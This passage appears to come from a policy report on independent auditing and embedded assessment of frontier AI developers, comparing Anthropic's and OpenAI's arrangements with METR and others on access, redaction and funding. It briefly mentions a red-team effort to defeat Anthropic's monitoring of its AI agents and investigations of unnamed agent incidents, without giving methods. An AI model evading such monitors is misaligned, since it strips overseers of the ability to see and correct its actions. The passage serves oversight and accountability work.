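Checking the first three premises properly requires access to a company's internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and they describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors get more access and examine the company as a whole as well as its models. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which they would need to do to be confident of the first premise.

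Outside reviewers have already found problems that wouldn't appear in a public compliance record, which would show only that a report exists. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't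 query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Even preparing for an assessment can improve a company's records. Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed its fourth incident while collecting files for METR, after its own search had missed them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's investigation of the four incidents was planned for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

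Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to longer arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees on site; Accenture and SecureBio also evaluate its models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
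| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company; Anthropic pays Accenture | Funding terms not established |

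Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic can't block METR's reports, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can require redactions. Both terms mattered in METR's first major report under them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

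That right to describe redactions is valuable because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was easier to check because METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The newer report concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, which is probably more useful to competitors, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

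Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Still, an assessor that Anthropic dismissed after an awkward finding could say so publicly, which would hurt the company.

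Another problem is that developers pay their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The yearly audits in Illinois will have a firmer legal basis from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation, and a more independent assessor would still have to use the same imperfect tests.

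Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want companies to give a reason whenever they refuse access, and assessors to state whether redactions affect their conclusions. A compliance tracker could record all of this without access to confidential material. Each assessment would have its own row showing the scope, the dates, who paid, what access the company refused and whether redactions affected the conclusions. The tracker would also need a rule for when findings expire, because Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software.
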